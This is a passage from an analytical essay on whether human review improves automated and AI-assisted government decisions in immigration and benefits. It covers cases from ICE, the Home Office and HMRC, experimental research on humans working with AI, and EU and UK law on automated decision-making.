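US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people the government wants to deport, and often has to decide whether to detain them until an immigration court hears their case. Since about 2013, its officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which considers facts such as family ties and links to the community. The government adopted the program to reduce detention by reserving it for people who might flee or be dangerous, according to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022). For years, outsiders could not check whether the program did this. Evans and Koulish were the first to obtain the algorithm and publish its method, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), when ICE was detaining more than 350,000 people a year.

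At first the program could recommend four outcomes: release on a promise to appear, release on bond, referral to a supervisor, or detention without bond. According to the plaintiffs' account in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a federal court opinion, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017. The Intercept (2020) reported data that also place the first change in 2015, before the Trump administration took office.

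Suppose ICE arrests Carlos, who has lived in New York for 20 years and has two children there. In 2014 the program might have recommended release, and the officer could have agreed. In 2018 it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The NYCLU, the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that officers who wanted to release someone had to override the program manually. Carlos's 20 years in New York may have counted against him, because the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* states that the altered program classed long-term residents as high risks.

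Review by a supervisor should have given Carlos a second chance, but the complaint by the ACLU's New York branch alleges that supervisors in ICE's New York office almost always detained the people referred to them. It also alleges that officers treated a "detain" recommendation as effectively binding. These are claims in a lawsuit, but they draw on ICE's data, which the plaintiffs' lawyers had to sue to get.

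ICE's detention records show officers overriding the software's release recommendations in February 2017, a month after President Trump's inauguration, to detain more people. About four months later, ICE rewrote the algorithm to match what officers were doing. This order of events suggests that officers were not deferring to the software. A low override rate after the rewrite may just mean that the software had come to recommend what officers were already doing.

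The rewrite still mattered. Before June 2017, an officer who disagreed with the new policy could point to a recommendation for release, much as Kentucky judges could share the blame for lenient bail with whoever wrote their recommendations. After that, she had to release Carlos on her own authority, even though her managers clearly wanted him detained. The law also limited her choices in some cases. Koulish (2018), in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, notes that Congress had made detention mandatory for certain groups.

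In March 2020 the court ruled against ICE and ordered it to stop using the altered program. According to the plaintiffs, an ICE official later revealed that the agency had not complied. The Bronx Times reported that a settlement then gave everyone covered by the case the right to a fair release assessment. The settlement may not have changed much. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises a later filing in which lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. They put the detention rate at 99.8 per cent, which implies roughly 500 people. That figure alone does not show what part, if any, the software still played, because an office that wants to detain nearly everyone can do so with or without a recommendation.

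### Reasons for a rejection, none for an acceptance

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants its staff should consider for a decision or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool and complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) before the ministry disclosed any. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit.

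According to Privacy International's reading of the documents, officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation but not a decision to accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The second rule may have a harmless reason, for example if an acceptance quickly triggers other work. But together the rules make accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it, and harder to reverse.

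A small calculation shows how the first rule could act as a default. Suppose an officer has six hours to handle 60 recommendations. Reading each record takes five minutes, accepting a recommendation takes one click, and writing a rejection takes four minutes. If she reads every record and accepts every recommendation, she finishes an hour early. She has time to reject 15, but if 20 are wrong, rejecting them all makes her 20 minutes late. Accepting all 60 without reading the records would save her five hours.

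The recommendation is a workflow default, since nothing happens until the official accepts it. The system closely resembles the Polish job centres' software, which asked for a typed justification whenever a counsellor changed a profile. Privacy International fears that officials with targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp recommendations for the same reason. It gives no acceptance rate, so the documents show the incentive but not how staff responded to it.

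The Home Office's reply appears in an ICO decision on a request for information about IPIC. The ministry says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject each one and are encouraged to reject inappropriate ones, and that there are no targets for either. It also denies that the tool is trained or profiles people. It says IPIC applies business rules that include or exclude records under certain conditions, and that managers then narrow the results to suit operational priorities.

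If that is accurate, IPIC is closer to a search filter than to the Dutch self-learning risk model, and an official could in principle find out why a name came up. The lack of a target for acceptances is also somewhat reassuring, but an official can still feel pressure to accept if managers count how many cases she completes. Requiring reasons for rejections can help managers learn which rules are faulty, and it may discourage an official from sparing only the people she likes. But acceptances produce no such record, although an undeserved one could end in someone's deportation.

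A reviewer also needs accurate data. Privacy International refers to thousands of immigration records with the wrong name, photograph or status. If a record wrongly states that a woman has no right to stay, IPIC may apply its rules correctly and still select her, and the officer will find that the recommendation matches her file. She can hardly correct the error, because migrants are not told that IPIC exists or how it uses their data. The Home Office has refused to list the actions IPIC recommends because it says migrants could game the system by submitting false information. Privacy International answers that a general list would not reveal how the rules work.

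### How a summary can shape an asylum decision

Asylum caseworkers decide whether someone would face persecution if returned home. They spend much of their time reading interview transcripts and official reports about conditions in other countries, and slow reading delays decisions. The Home Office therefore tested two AI tools between May and December 2024. One summarises the interview, and the other answers questions by finding and summarising country reports.

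The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had an AI tool with those who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Users who wanted to continue | 65% | 54% |

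Based on the 32 per cent reduction, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Staff logged their own cases, and the ministry chose offices that were available rather than representative, so the savings are rough estimates, but they are large enough to matter to an office with a backlog.

Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible precaution with real asylum claims, but it meant the pilot could not test whether caseworkers would notice a serious mistake. In a full rollout with the same error rate and no specialists, 90 in every 1,000 claims would start from a faulty summary. Keeping the specialists' checks would use up some of the 23 minutes.

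The Home Office made only a limited check of decision quality. Its quality team reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion in both. The evaluation omits the sample size, and a small sample could easily miss a modest decline in quality. According to the evaluation, outcomes did not differ significantly for the most common nationality, but the numbers were too small to test every group.

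The researchers checked for over-reliance by asking users. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries thought a summary had influenced their decision or could do so. Their reason was that the tool does not replace any stage of the process. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who never learns that a fact was missing has no reason to think its absence influenced her.

Suppose that on page 12 of his interview transcript, Samuel says police detained him in March. On page 41 he corrects the date to May, just after his brother's funeral. The summary gives only the first date, so a hospital letter about his injuries, dated May, seems to contradict him, and the caseworker starts to doubt the rest of his story. She now has a reason to refuse him, even though the summary did not recommend refusal. If she had read the transcript first, she would probably have seen that he had corrected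 a mistake.

The pilot summaries made this harder to catch because they did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the tool simple, but some caseworkers said their absence removed most of the time saving. Only 42 per cent of survey respondents thought a summary contained the right amount of information. However, a summary could have highlighted Samuel's correction on page 41, which a tired reader might miss. A caseworker who had interviewed him herself might also remember it.

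A legal opinion obtained by critics of the tools similarly stresses that both "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of only indexing the original, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The Home Office replies that neither tool can decide a claim, and that caseworkers still have to open the full country report. For the search tool, this at least puts the original in front of them. The Home Office also says it deliberately limited what the search tool can do to prevent over-reliance.

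The policy search has spread further than the summaries. In November 2025 the minister Alex Norris told parliament in a written answer that all asylum decision-makers had access to the policy search and that a full rollout of the summaries would follow in the new year (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). In March 2026 he again described both tools as having been piloted (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Asked in April how the ministry was monitoring their early use, he replied that the summaries were designed with a "human in the loop" (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). These answers do not establish that the summaries have reached every caseworker. In June the Open Rights Group (2026), which campaigns on digital rights, was still calling for published, independently reviewed findings and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers.

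### Child benefit and the missing return journey

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families in Britain. A parent may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family has emigrated. HMRC wanted to find such cases with Home Office travel data, which come mainly from the details that airlines submit before a journey. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, parliament's spending watchdog, details how this went wrong.

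Niamh is an invented nurse in Belfast with two children. She flies to Spain on holiday, returns through Dublin and takes the bus home. The data contain her flight out of the UK but no flight back. Under the 2025 procedure, HMRC would stop her £44.95 a week at once and send her a 14-page form with 73 questions. She would have to use tickets, bank statements and letters from the school and the doctor to prove that she still lived in Belfast. HMRC collects tax on her monthly pay, which would be good evidence, but nobody would check it before stopping the payments.

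The Home Office had warned that the travel data alone could not establish residence. In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs of continued work in the UK before opening an enquiry. Those staff were not available in time for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The period covered by the data also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards.

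| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August to October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel data | Flights, 12 months | Flights, five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| Check of pay records | Before any contact | Moved to the end, then applied to open cases from late October | Before any contact |
| Payment | Stopped at once | Stopped at once | Stopped if no reply within a month |
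| First form | 14 questions | 73 for trips to most of Europe, up to 18 for other destinations | Up to 15 |
| Found eligible | 39% of 3,656 enquiries | 61% of about 23,700 closed | Just over half of about 650 closed by late July |

By October 2025 HMRC had stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. HMRC's chief executive gave the latest figures in a letter to parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had found about 14,400 of the claimants (roughly 60 per cent) eligible and about 9,300 ineligible, with some 100 cases still open. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported a higher figure of 71 per cent, but this counted everyone whose payments had resumed by the end of December, including some whose cases were still under enquiry. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants, or 90 per cent, were eligible.

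Even the ineligible total may be inaccurate, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. The total rose from 1,000 claimants at the end of December to 9,600 by the end of February. Many had no doubt moved abroad, but others may have missed the letter or given up on the form, and the published figures do not separate these groups. Some ineligible people may also have been classed as eligible, since HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

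Dropping the payroll check caused some of the harm, but the larger problem was HMRC's default of stopping payments before asking whether claimants were still eligible. When HMRC restored a simplified version of the check, it cleared 5,327 people, whose payments might never have stopped if staff had run it first. It did not clear about 9,000 other eligible claimants, some of whom were probably self-employed or not in paid work and so would not have appeared in the payroll records. Even in the pilot, which used the more careful check, almost four in ten people who lost their payments were eligible.

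HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff opened the enquiries, suspended the payments by hand and interpreted claimants' evidence. That may well be true, but the person who suspended Niamh's benefit would have had a travel record with known gaps, no check against pay records and little experience of such cases. As in the manual phase of Robodebt, an official carried out each step without the information that would have exposed the mistake.

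Some travel records were for journeys that never took place. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Better software would not have detected the seizure either, unless somebody had asked the parents. But it might have helped with the check against payroll records, which HMRC dropped because it lacked trained staff. A system that compared travel records with payroll data could have sent only the doubtful cases to experienced officers. In this respect, HMRC's process had too little automation as well as too little review.

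Senior managers might have stopped the changes, but none was responsible for the whole scheme. Operational and policy staff dropped the check and lengthened the form at a workshop in May 2025. A government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover how HMRC used the data afterwards. HMRC tracked the ineligible claims it found and the losses it prevented, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible families. It realised something was wrong around mid-October, as calls from claimants increased. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

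HMRC then moved quickly. It stopped opening new cases at the end of October, applied the pay check to those already open, apologised and gave people four more weeks to reply. Families found eligible received their missing payments. By April 2026 HMRC had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It regards the low number of complaints as a good sign, but parents who had to find a doctor's letter and three months of bank statements may not have wanted to fill in a complaint form as well.

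HMRC's best argument is that the alternatives also burden families. It could regularly ask all 6.9 million to reconfirm their eligibility, whereas the first rollout affected about one in 300. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. Child benefit error and fraud cost about £270 million a year. These are good reasons to use travel data, but they don't justify stopping payments before people can reply, because in the second rollout HMRC gives people a month to reply and still finds many ineligible claims. Nearly half of the cases closed by late July were ineligible, and that share may rise, since eligible people tended to clear their cases first in 2025.

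Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering using travel data from a longer period, this time deliberately and with safeguards against pursuing absences that ended before a claim began. This would probably flag more families who came home long ago, but under the current rules they would at least keep their benefit while they answered the letter.

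## Would more human review make decisions better?

More human review makes decisions better only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. This is hard when a system is usually right, because reviewers have far more chances to introduce a mistake than to correct one. Involving a person does not by itself ensure good decisions. HMRC staff made each child benefit suspension by hand and still cut off more eligible families than ineligible ones.

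### The case for relying on AI

Even highly trained decision-makers are less reliable than the careful, unhurried official with whom critics of automation sometimes compare AI. The legal scholars Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to an invented lawsuit about a car accident. The injured passenger would get $750,000 for pain and similar harm under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped this at $250,000. In some versions, the court had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, it had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the researchers took to mean the state where both people lived. By their definition, the judges followed the law 52 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. In one version, judges with identical files split almost evenly.

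In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the language model GPT-5 the same materials 200 times. It chose the legally correct state every time, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment probably understates how well judges decide real cases, because they worked without the clerks and extra time they would normally have, though few benefits officials have clerks either.

Irrelevant facts can also influence people. In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), 31 federal judges who decided a simulated war crimes appeal were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but GPT-4o was not. Sympathy made no clear difference to the judges in the car accident case, so this bias seems to depend on the kind of case.

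A second check of every file would also make the queue longer unless the agency hired more people. If Maria's office took four months to reach the right answer about her housing benefit, she might lose the flat anyway. People can go without benefits even when no algorithm is involved. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to US food benefits, notes that agencies refuse many eligible people over missed interviews or application errors. The call centres are hard to staff because the rules are complex.

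Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses these complaints to argue for AI in high-volume decisions with fairly clear criteria, such as disability claims. If one of several thousand examiners has an odd prejudice, a court that reverses one of her decisions helps that claimant but probably not the people whose files she opens next week, whereas ordering a correction to a shared system changes every later case. Caputo would leave contested value choices to democratic institutions and accepts that officials may defer too readily to the software, but argues that human decisions also have high error rates and that their errors are harder to find and correct.

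### What happens when people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. Supporters of review often assume that the combination will beat both. It did so when people were better than the AI, outperforming people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

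Two of the tasks had the same experimental design, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People introduced four more errors per 100 answers than they fixed with the hotel reviews, but fixed 17 more than they introduced with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI. If so, an agency loses the main reason to have its staff check the software when they can no longer assess claims well without it.

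Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is much help in predicting what would happen in a particular benefits office.

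In one legal task, by contrast, reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than either the assistant alone or reviewers without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed requests for default judgment, in which a plaintiff asks to win because the defendant never responded. Reviewers with the assistant followed some bad advice but caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad.

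### When review lowers the number of errors

The earlier formula for the errors left after review also shows when review helps. As before, *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. The share of errors that reviewers detect and correct, *c* in that formula, is *d* here. Review fixes *e* × *d* and introduces (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it lowers the number of errors only if:

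*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a system makes 100,000 benefit decisions and gets 5,000 of them (5 per cent) wrong. Suppose also that reviewers catch 40 per cent of these errors.

| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,000 | 2,850 | 5,850 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 950 | 3,950 |

The reviewers in the first row overturn only 3 per cent of correct decisions, but they still introduce more errors than they fix. The break-even rate is about 2.1 per cent. Because there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, reviewers reduce errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County did depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, but that alone does not show a ratio this high. Reviewers who override at random help only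 if the system is wrong more than half the time.

The inequality compares AI with review to AI without it. Officials who decided all 100,000 claims unaided and got one in ten wrong would make 10,000 errors, so claimants would be better off with AI and the harmful review in the first row than with no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their averages. An agency can therefore truthfully report that its officials make fewer mistakes with AI, even when their review adds mistakes to the AI's work.

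Realistic values for *d* seem to vary widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If benefits officials caught 30 per cent, review would stop helping once they overturned about 1.6 per cent of correct decisions. The default judgment reviewers caught more than half of their assistant's mistakes, so they could overturn a larger share of correct decisions before review stopped helping.

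### What stronger models do to the sum

Newer models make fewer legal errors. In Posner and Saran's car accident case, GPT-4o followed the law 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5 always did. Later models are stronger still, but a perfect score on one legal question does not establish how often a model would make errors in housing benefit decisions.

Suppose a better model cuts the error rate in the example from 5 per cent to 1, leaving 1,000 wrong decisions and 99,000 right ones. If reviewers are as accurate as before, catching 40 per cent of the errors and overturning 1 per cent of the correct decisions, they fix 400 errors and introduce 990. Review now raises the number of errors from 1,000 to 1,590, whereas with the earlier model it cut them from 5,000 to 3,950.

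Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, partly because those errors look more convincing. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer sounded reasonable but cited a case that did not support it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 on 6.7 per cent of the problems, Perplexity on 15 per cent and Meta AI on 31.7 per cent. Meta AI often applied the rules on when courts must enforce a contract as they stood before an amendment, and a reviewer who had learned the old rules would probably agree with the answer.

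Things are also harder to spot when they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of targets when targets were uncommon. In one study, when only one image in ten contained a target, pooling more people's answers increased the share they missed. Pooling usually cancels out individual mistakes, but not when most people miss the same thing. Better AI may also make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

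Reviewers who trust the system more will probably also overturn fewer correct decisions. Suppose *d* falls to 20 per cent and *f* to 0.1 per cent. Reviewers now fix 200 errors and introduce 99, so review again reduces errors, but only by one for every 990 files, compared with one for every 95 when the system was wrong 5 per cent of the time and reviewers overturned 1 per cent of correct decisions. Claimants as a group are much better off, with 899 errors instead of 3,950. But an agency that still pays people to read every file gets very little for the money, and might do better to spend it on the cases most likely to be wrong.

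### Errors that cost more than others

The inequality counts every error equally, although a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong payment. Multiplying each side by the harm its errors do accounts for this.

Nearly all of the system's errors may be wrong refusals. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on rules about who is eligible for a programme and which claims a policy covers. In its March 2026 tests, no model approved an ineligible applicant or a claim that was not covered, and the models' mistakes went against people with valid claims. Suppose that all 5,000 errors in the first example are wrong refusals, and that the 2,850 mistakes reviewers make are all payments to people who don't qualify. Review then does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is at least 1.43 times as bad as a wrong payment, which most people would probably accept. If reviewers are suspicious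 and instead turn correct approvals into refusals, their mistakes also fall on eligible claimants, and review does more harm than good.

What reviewers look for depends partly on which errors cost the agency money. From October 2027, American states that get at least 6 per cent of their food benefit spending wrong must cover part of the programme's cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that the error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, and that auditors estimate it from a sample of households that receive benefits. That sample excludes households that the state wrongly refused. Managers who must lower the rate therefore have much more reason to review payments than refusals.

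### One flaw, thousands of cases

An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. GPT-4.1, an older model, followed the law in 50 per cent of Posner and Saran's runs, almost exactly the judges' rate. The judges' mistakes were scattered, but the model got every case right when the law of the two people's shared home state applied and every case wrong when the law of the accident's location applied. The model may have been applying a rule that people from the same state always get their own state's law.

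In a benefits office, a flaw like this might make the system count every holiday payout as regular income. Reviewers' overall detection rate would then also be misleading, because they might catch 40 per cent of errors by correcting every mistyped date and none of the misread payouts. If each reviewer sees only a few payout cases, and each looks plausible, they may all miss a pattern that affects thousands of people. Robodebt's tribunal members did notice the problem, but the department kept averaging income in other cases.

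Caputo's point about central correction is the best answer to this objection, since a repeated flaw needs only one repair. But the flaw keeps harming people until someone finds it, and the repair may not last. *Confidently Wrong* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7 per cent on one set of rules in March 2026 and 98.5 per cent in April under the same model name. An agency that had measured its error rate in March would have had the wrong number a month later, and although this change was an improvement, the next could make the model worse.

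### Where does the right answer come from?

Few agencies can put numbers into the inequality, because they would need to know which decisions were wrong. Auditors of American food benefits find wrong decisions by reopening the file, interviewing the household again and collecting new information. That takes far more work than the 5 or 10 minutes per check that Chohlas-Wood assumes for routine review before payment.

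Chohlas-Wood's paper simulates review in the 27 American jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that start above the 6 per cent threshold. Of these, 26 got below it when AI flagged possible errors for staff to check and a statistical risk score ranked the cases. Review based on risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. These results are promising for combining AI with human checks, but the simulation assumes that AI flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that staff correct 80 per cent of those they check. Nobody has measured either figure for this use. The simulation also assumes that AI cannot find income a claimant never reported, and a caseworker with only the same papers would be unlikely to find it either.

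Even experts' answer keys can be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited a test of 300 tax calculations and found that the program behind the official answers had wrongly let one line of the tax form go below zero. Correcting this changed 27 answers, so a model's score could have been wrong by as much as nine percentage points. This happened in tax arithmetic, which is about as clear-cut as administrative work gets. In the car accident case, Posner and Saran doubt that the "most significant relationship" test has only one right answer. If it has more than one, some of the judges' supposed errors were legitimate uses of discretion.

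*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) finds that existing research on AI legal work in general barely describes how often the tools fail, how badly, or how detectably. An agency that doesn't know its error rate, how serious its errors are, or how often review catches them can't claim that review improves its decisions or that review is useless.

### A hearing with reasons

Even if an agency proved that its software made fewer mistakes without reviewers, Maria might still be owed an explanation and a chance to answer it, partly because her answer could make the decision more accurate. She knows that her employer paid out her holiday, which the summary left out, and she may know things that no document in the file contains. Even a careful reviewer who reads the same papers as the software cannot supply that information.

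But people also have a claim to be heard, even if it doesn't change the result. Caputo argues that procedural justice requires people to understand the grounds for a decision and to have a real opportunity to contest it. Debates about human oversight usually focus on whether the official uses good judgement. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects to this focus and asks whether the person subject to the decision "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" it. An official who approves Maria's refusal after reading her whole file would meet the standard of good judgement but could still leave her without that room.

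AI could improve hearings as well as threaten them. Many claimants now get a form letter that cites obscure criteria. With a language model, the office could tell Maria that it refused her because her latest payslip shows 1,900 euros, and that she should send proof if the figure includes a one-off payment. That letter would help her more than a caseworker's unexplained key press. But the model could produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and Maria would then spend her appeal answering the wrong point. Caputo recommends checking each reason against the file and testing whether it holds in similar cases, and adds that officials are also poor at reporting why they made a decision.

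A hearing can also expose a bad rule. The judges in the car accident experiment seemed reluctant to apply the Kansas cap: 31 per cent applied it, but 46 per cent should have under the researchers' reading of the law. Posner and Saran think some judges may have found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The researchers treated this departure from the law as error, but in 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Until that ruling, software that follows the rules perfectly would have applied the cap whenever the law called for it. But discretion can also lead to injustice. Judges in Virginia used similar freedom to show more leniency to white defendants than to black defendants with the same risk scores.

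The right to a hearing does not require an official to look at every file. A caseworker can approve 200 draft decisions a day without hearing from any of the claimants. Before the refusal takes effect, Maria needs to be able to reach someone who will listen to her explanation about the holiday pay and has the authority to grant the claim.

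## Does the law require review that is real?

The law only partly requires real review. Under EU and British data protection law, a decision that an official merely signs still counts as automated, and at least one court has examined whether the official's review was real. But these laws mainly regulate what happens when real review is missing. None of the main rules in the EU, Britain, the United States or Canada clearly requires an agency to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

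### A signature that does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing Maria's housing benefit would have such an effect. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review", according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies if an official approves every recommendation without reading it.

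The article's three exceptions let an organisation automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. A benefits office will usually need the third, since claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent freely. Under the first two exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but under the third, legislators choose the suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore authorise a decision default, as long as the law includes such safeguards for the people affected.

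In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud counted as solely automated, although Uber said staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the court found these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that Uber had not heard the drivers, and that the court had no examples of staff speaking to a driver before making a block permanent. Uber lost on this point because it could not show what its reviewers had done. An agency that records only reviewers' names and approvals could have the same difficulty.

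In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine.

### When a score is already the decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from someone else and having an employee sign the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and lenders decide whether to lend. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

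The court had to decide whether a score could be a "decision" under Article 22. Nobody disputed that software produced the scores or that the article covers refusals of credit (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court relied on the German judges' account that, in practice, a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

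The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office. Suppose a contractor scores housing claims, and officials refuse 97 of every 100 claimants with low scores. A refused claimant could argue that the contractor's score was the decision. But the ruling sets no percentage, and officials who carefully review an accurate score might agree with it just as often. A court would also need to know what the officials read and how long they took.

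The ruling may also help people challenge some forms of case selection. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a high risk score stopped Amina's payments until an official dealt with her file. She could argue that stopping the money was already an automated decision with a significant effect, whoever decided the claim later. A Rotterdam resident whose score led only to a home visit would have a weaker argument, because she would have to show that the visit affected her as seriously as a legal decision would.

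People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Rijo describes a 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they want to withhold information as a trade secret, they must submit that claim to an authority or court. Amina could have learned from such an explanation that her citizenship had raised her score.

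These protections cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that many risks of discrimination are much the same when a person takes part, because people may follow the computer blindly or to reduce their own responsibility. A reviewer who reads each file but trusts a biased score may take the decision outside Article 22 without removing the bias.

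### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, whether or not the decision is solely automated. These systems include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and many uses in immigration. Developers must build them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias". Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

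Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. In Skitka's second flight experiment, students who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the computer failed to announce. A developer could comply with Article 14 by adding a warning and a training module. The article does not expressly require anyone to test whether these help overseers notice more errors.

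The Act also has gaps where a workflow default may operate. A system in a high-risk area can avoid being classed as high-risk if it only prepares an assessment, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The supplier of a tool that summarises Maria's file might claim this exception, even though the summary hid her holiday payout. Simple software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so a Robodebt-style calculation would probably fall outside it.

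The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and immigration. The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main rule requiring human review in Europe.

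### Britain's move to a right of challenge

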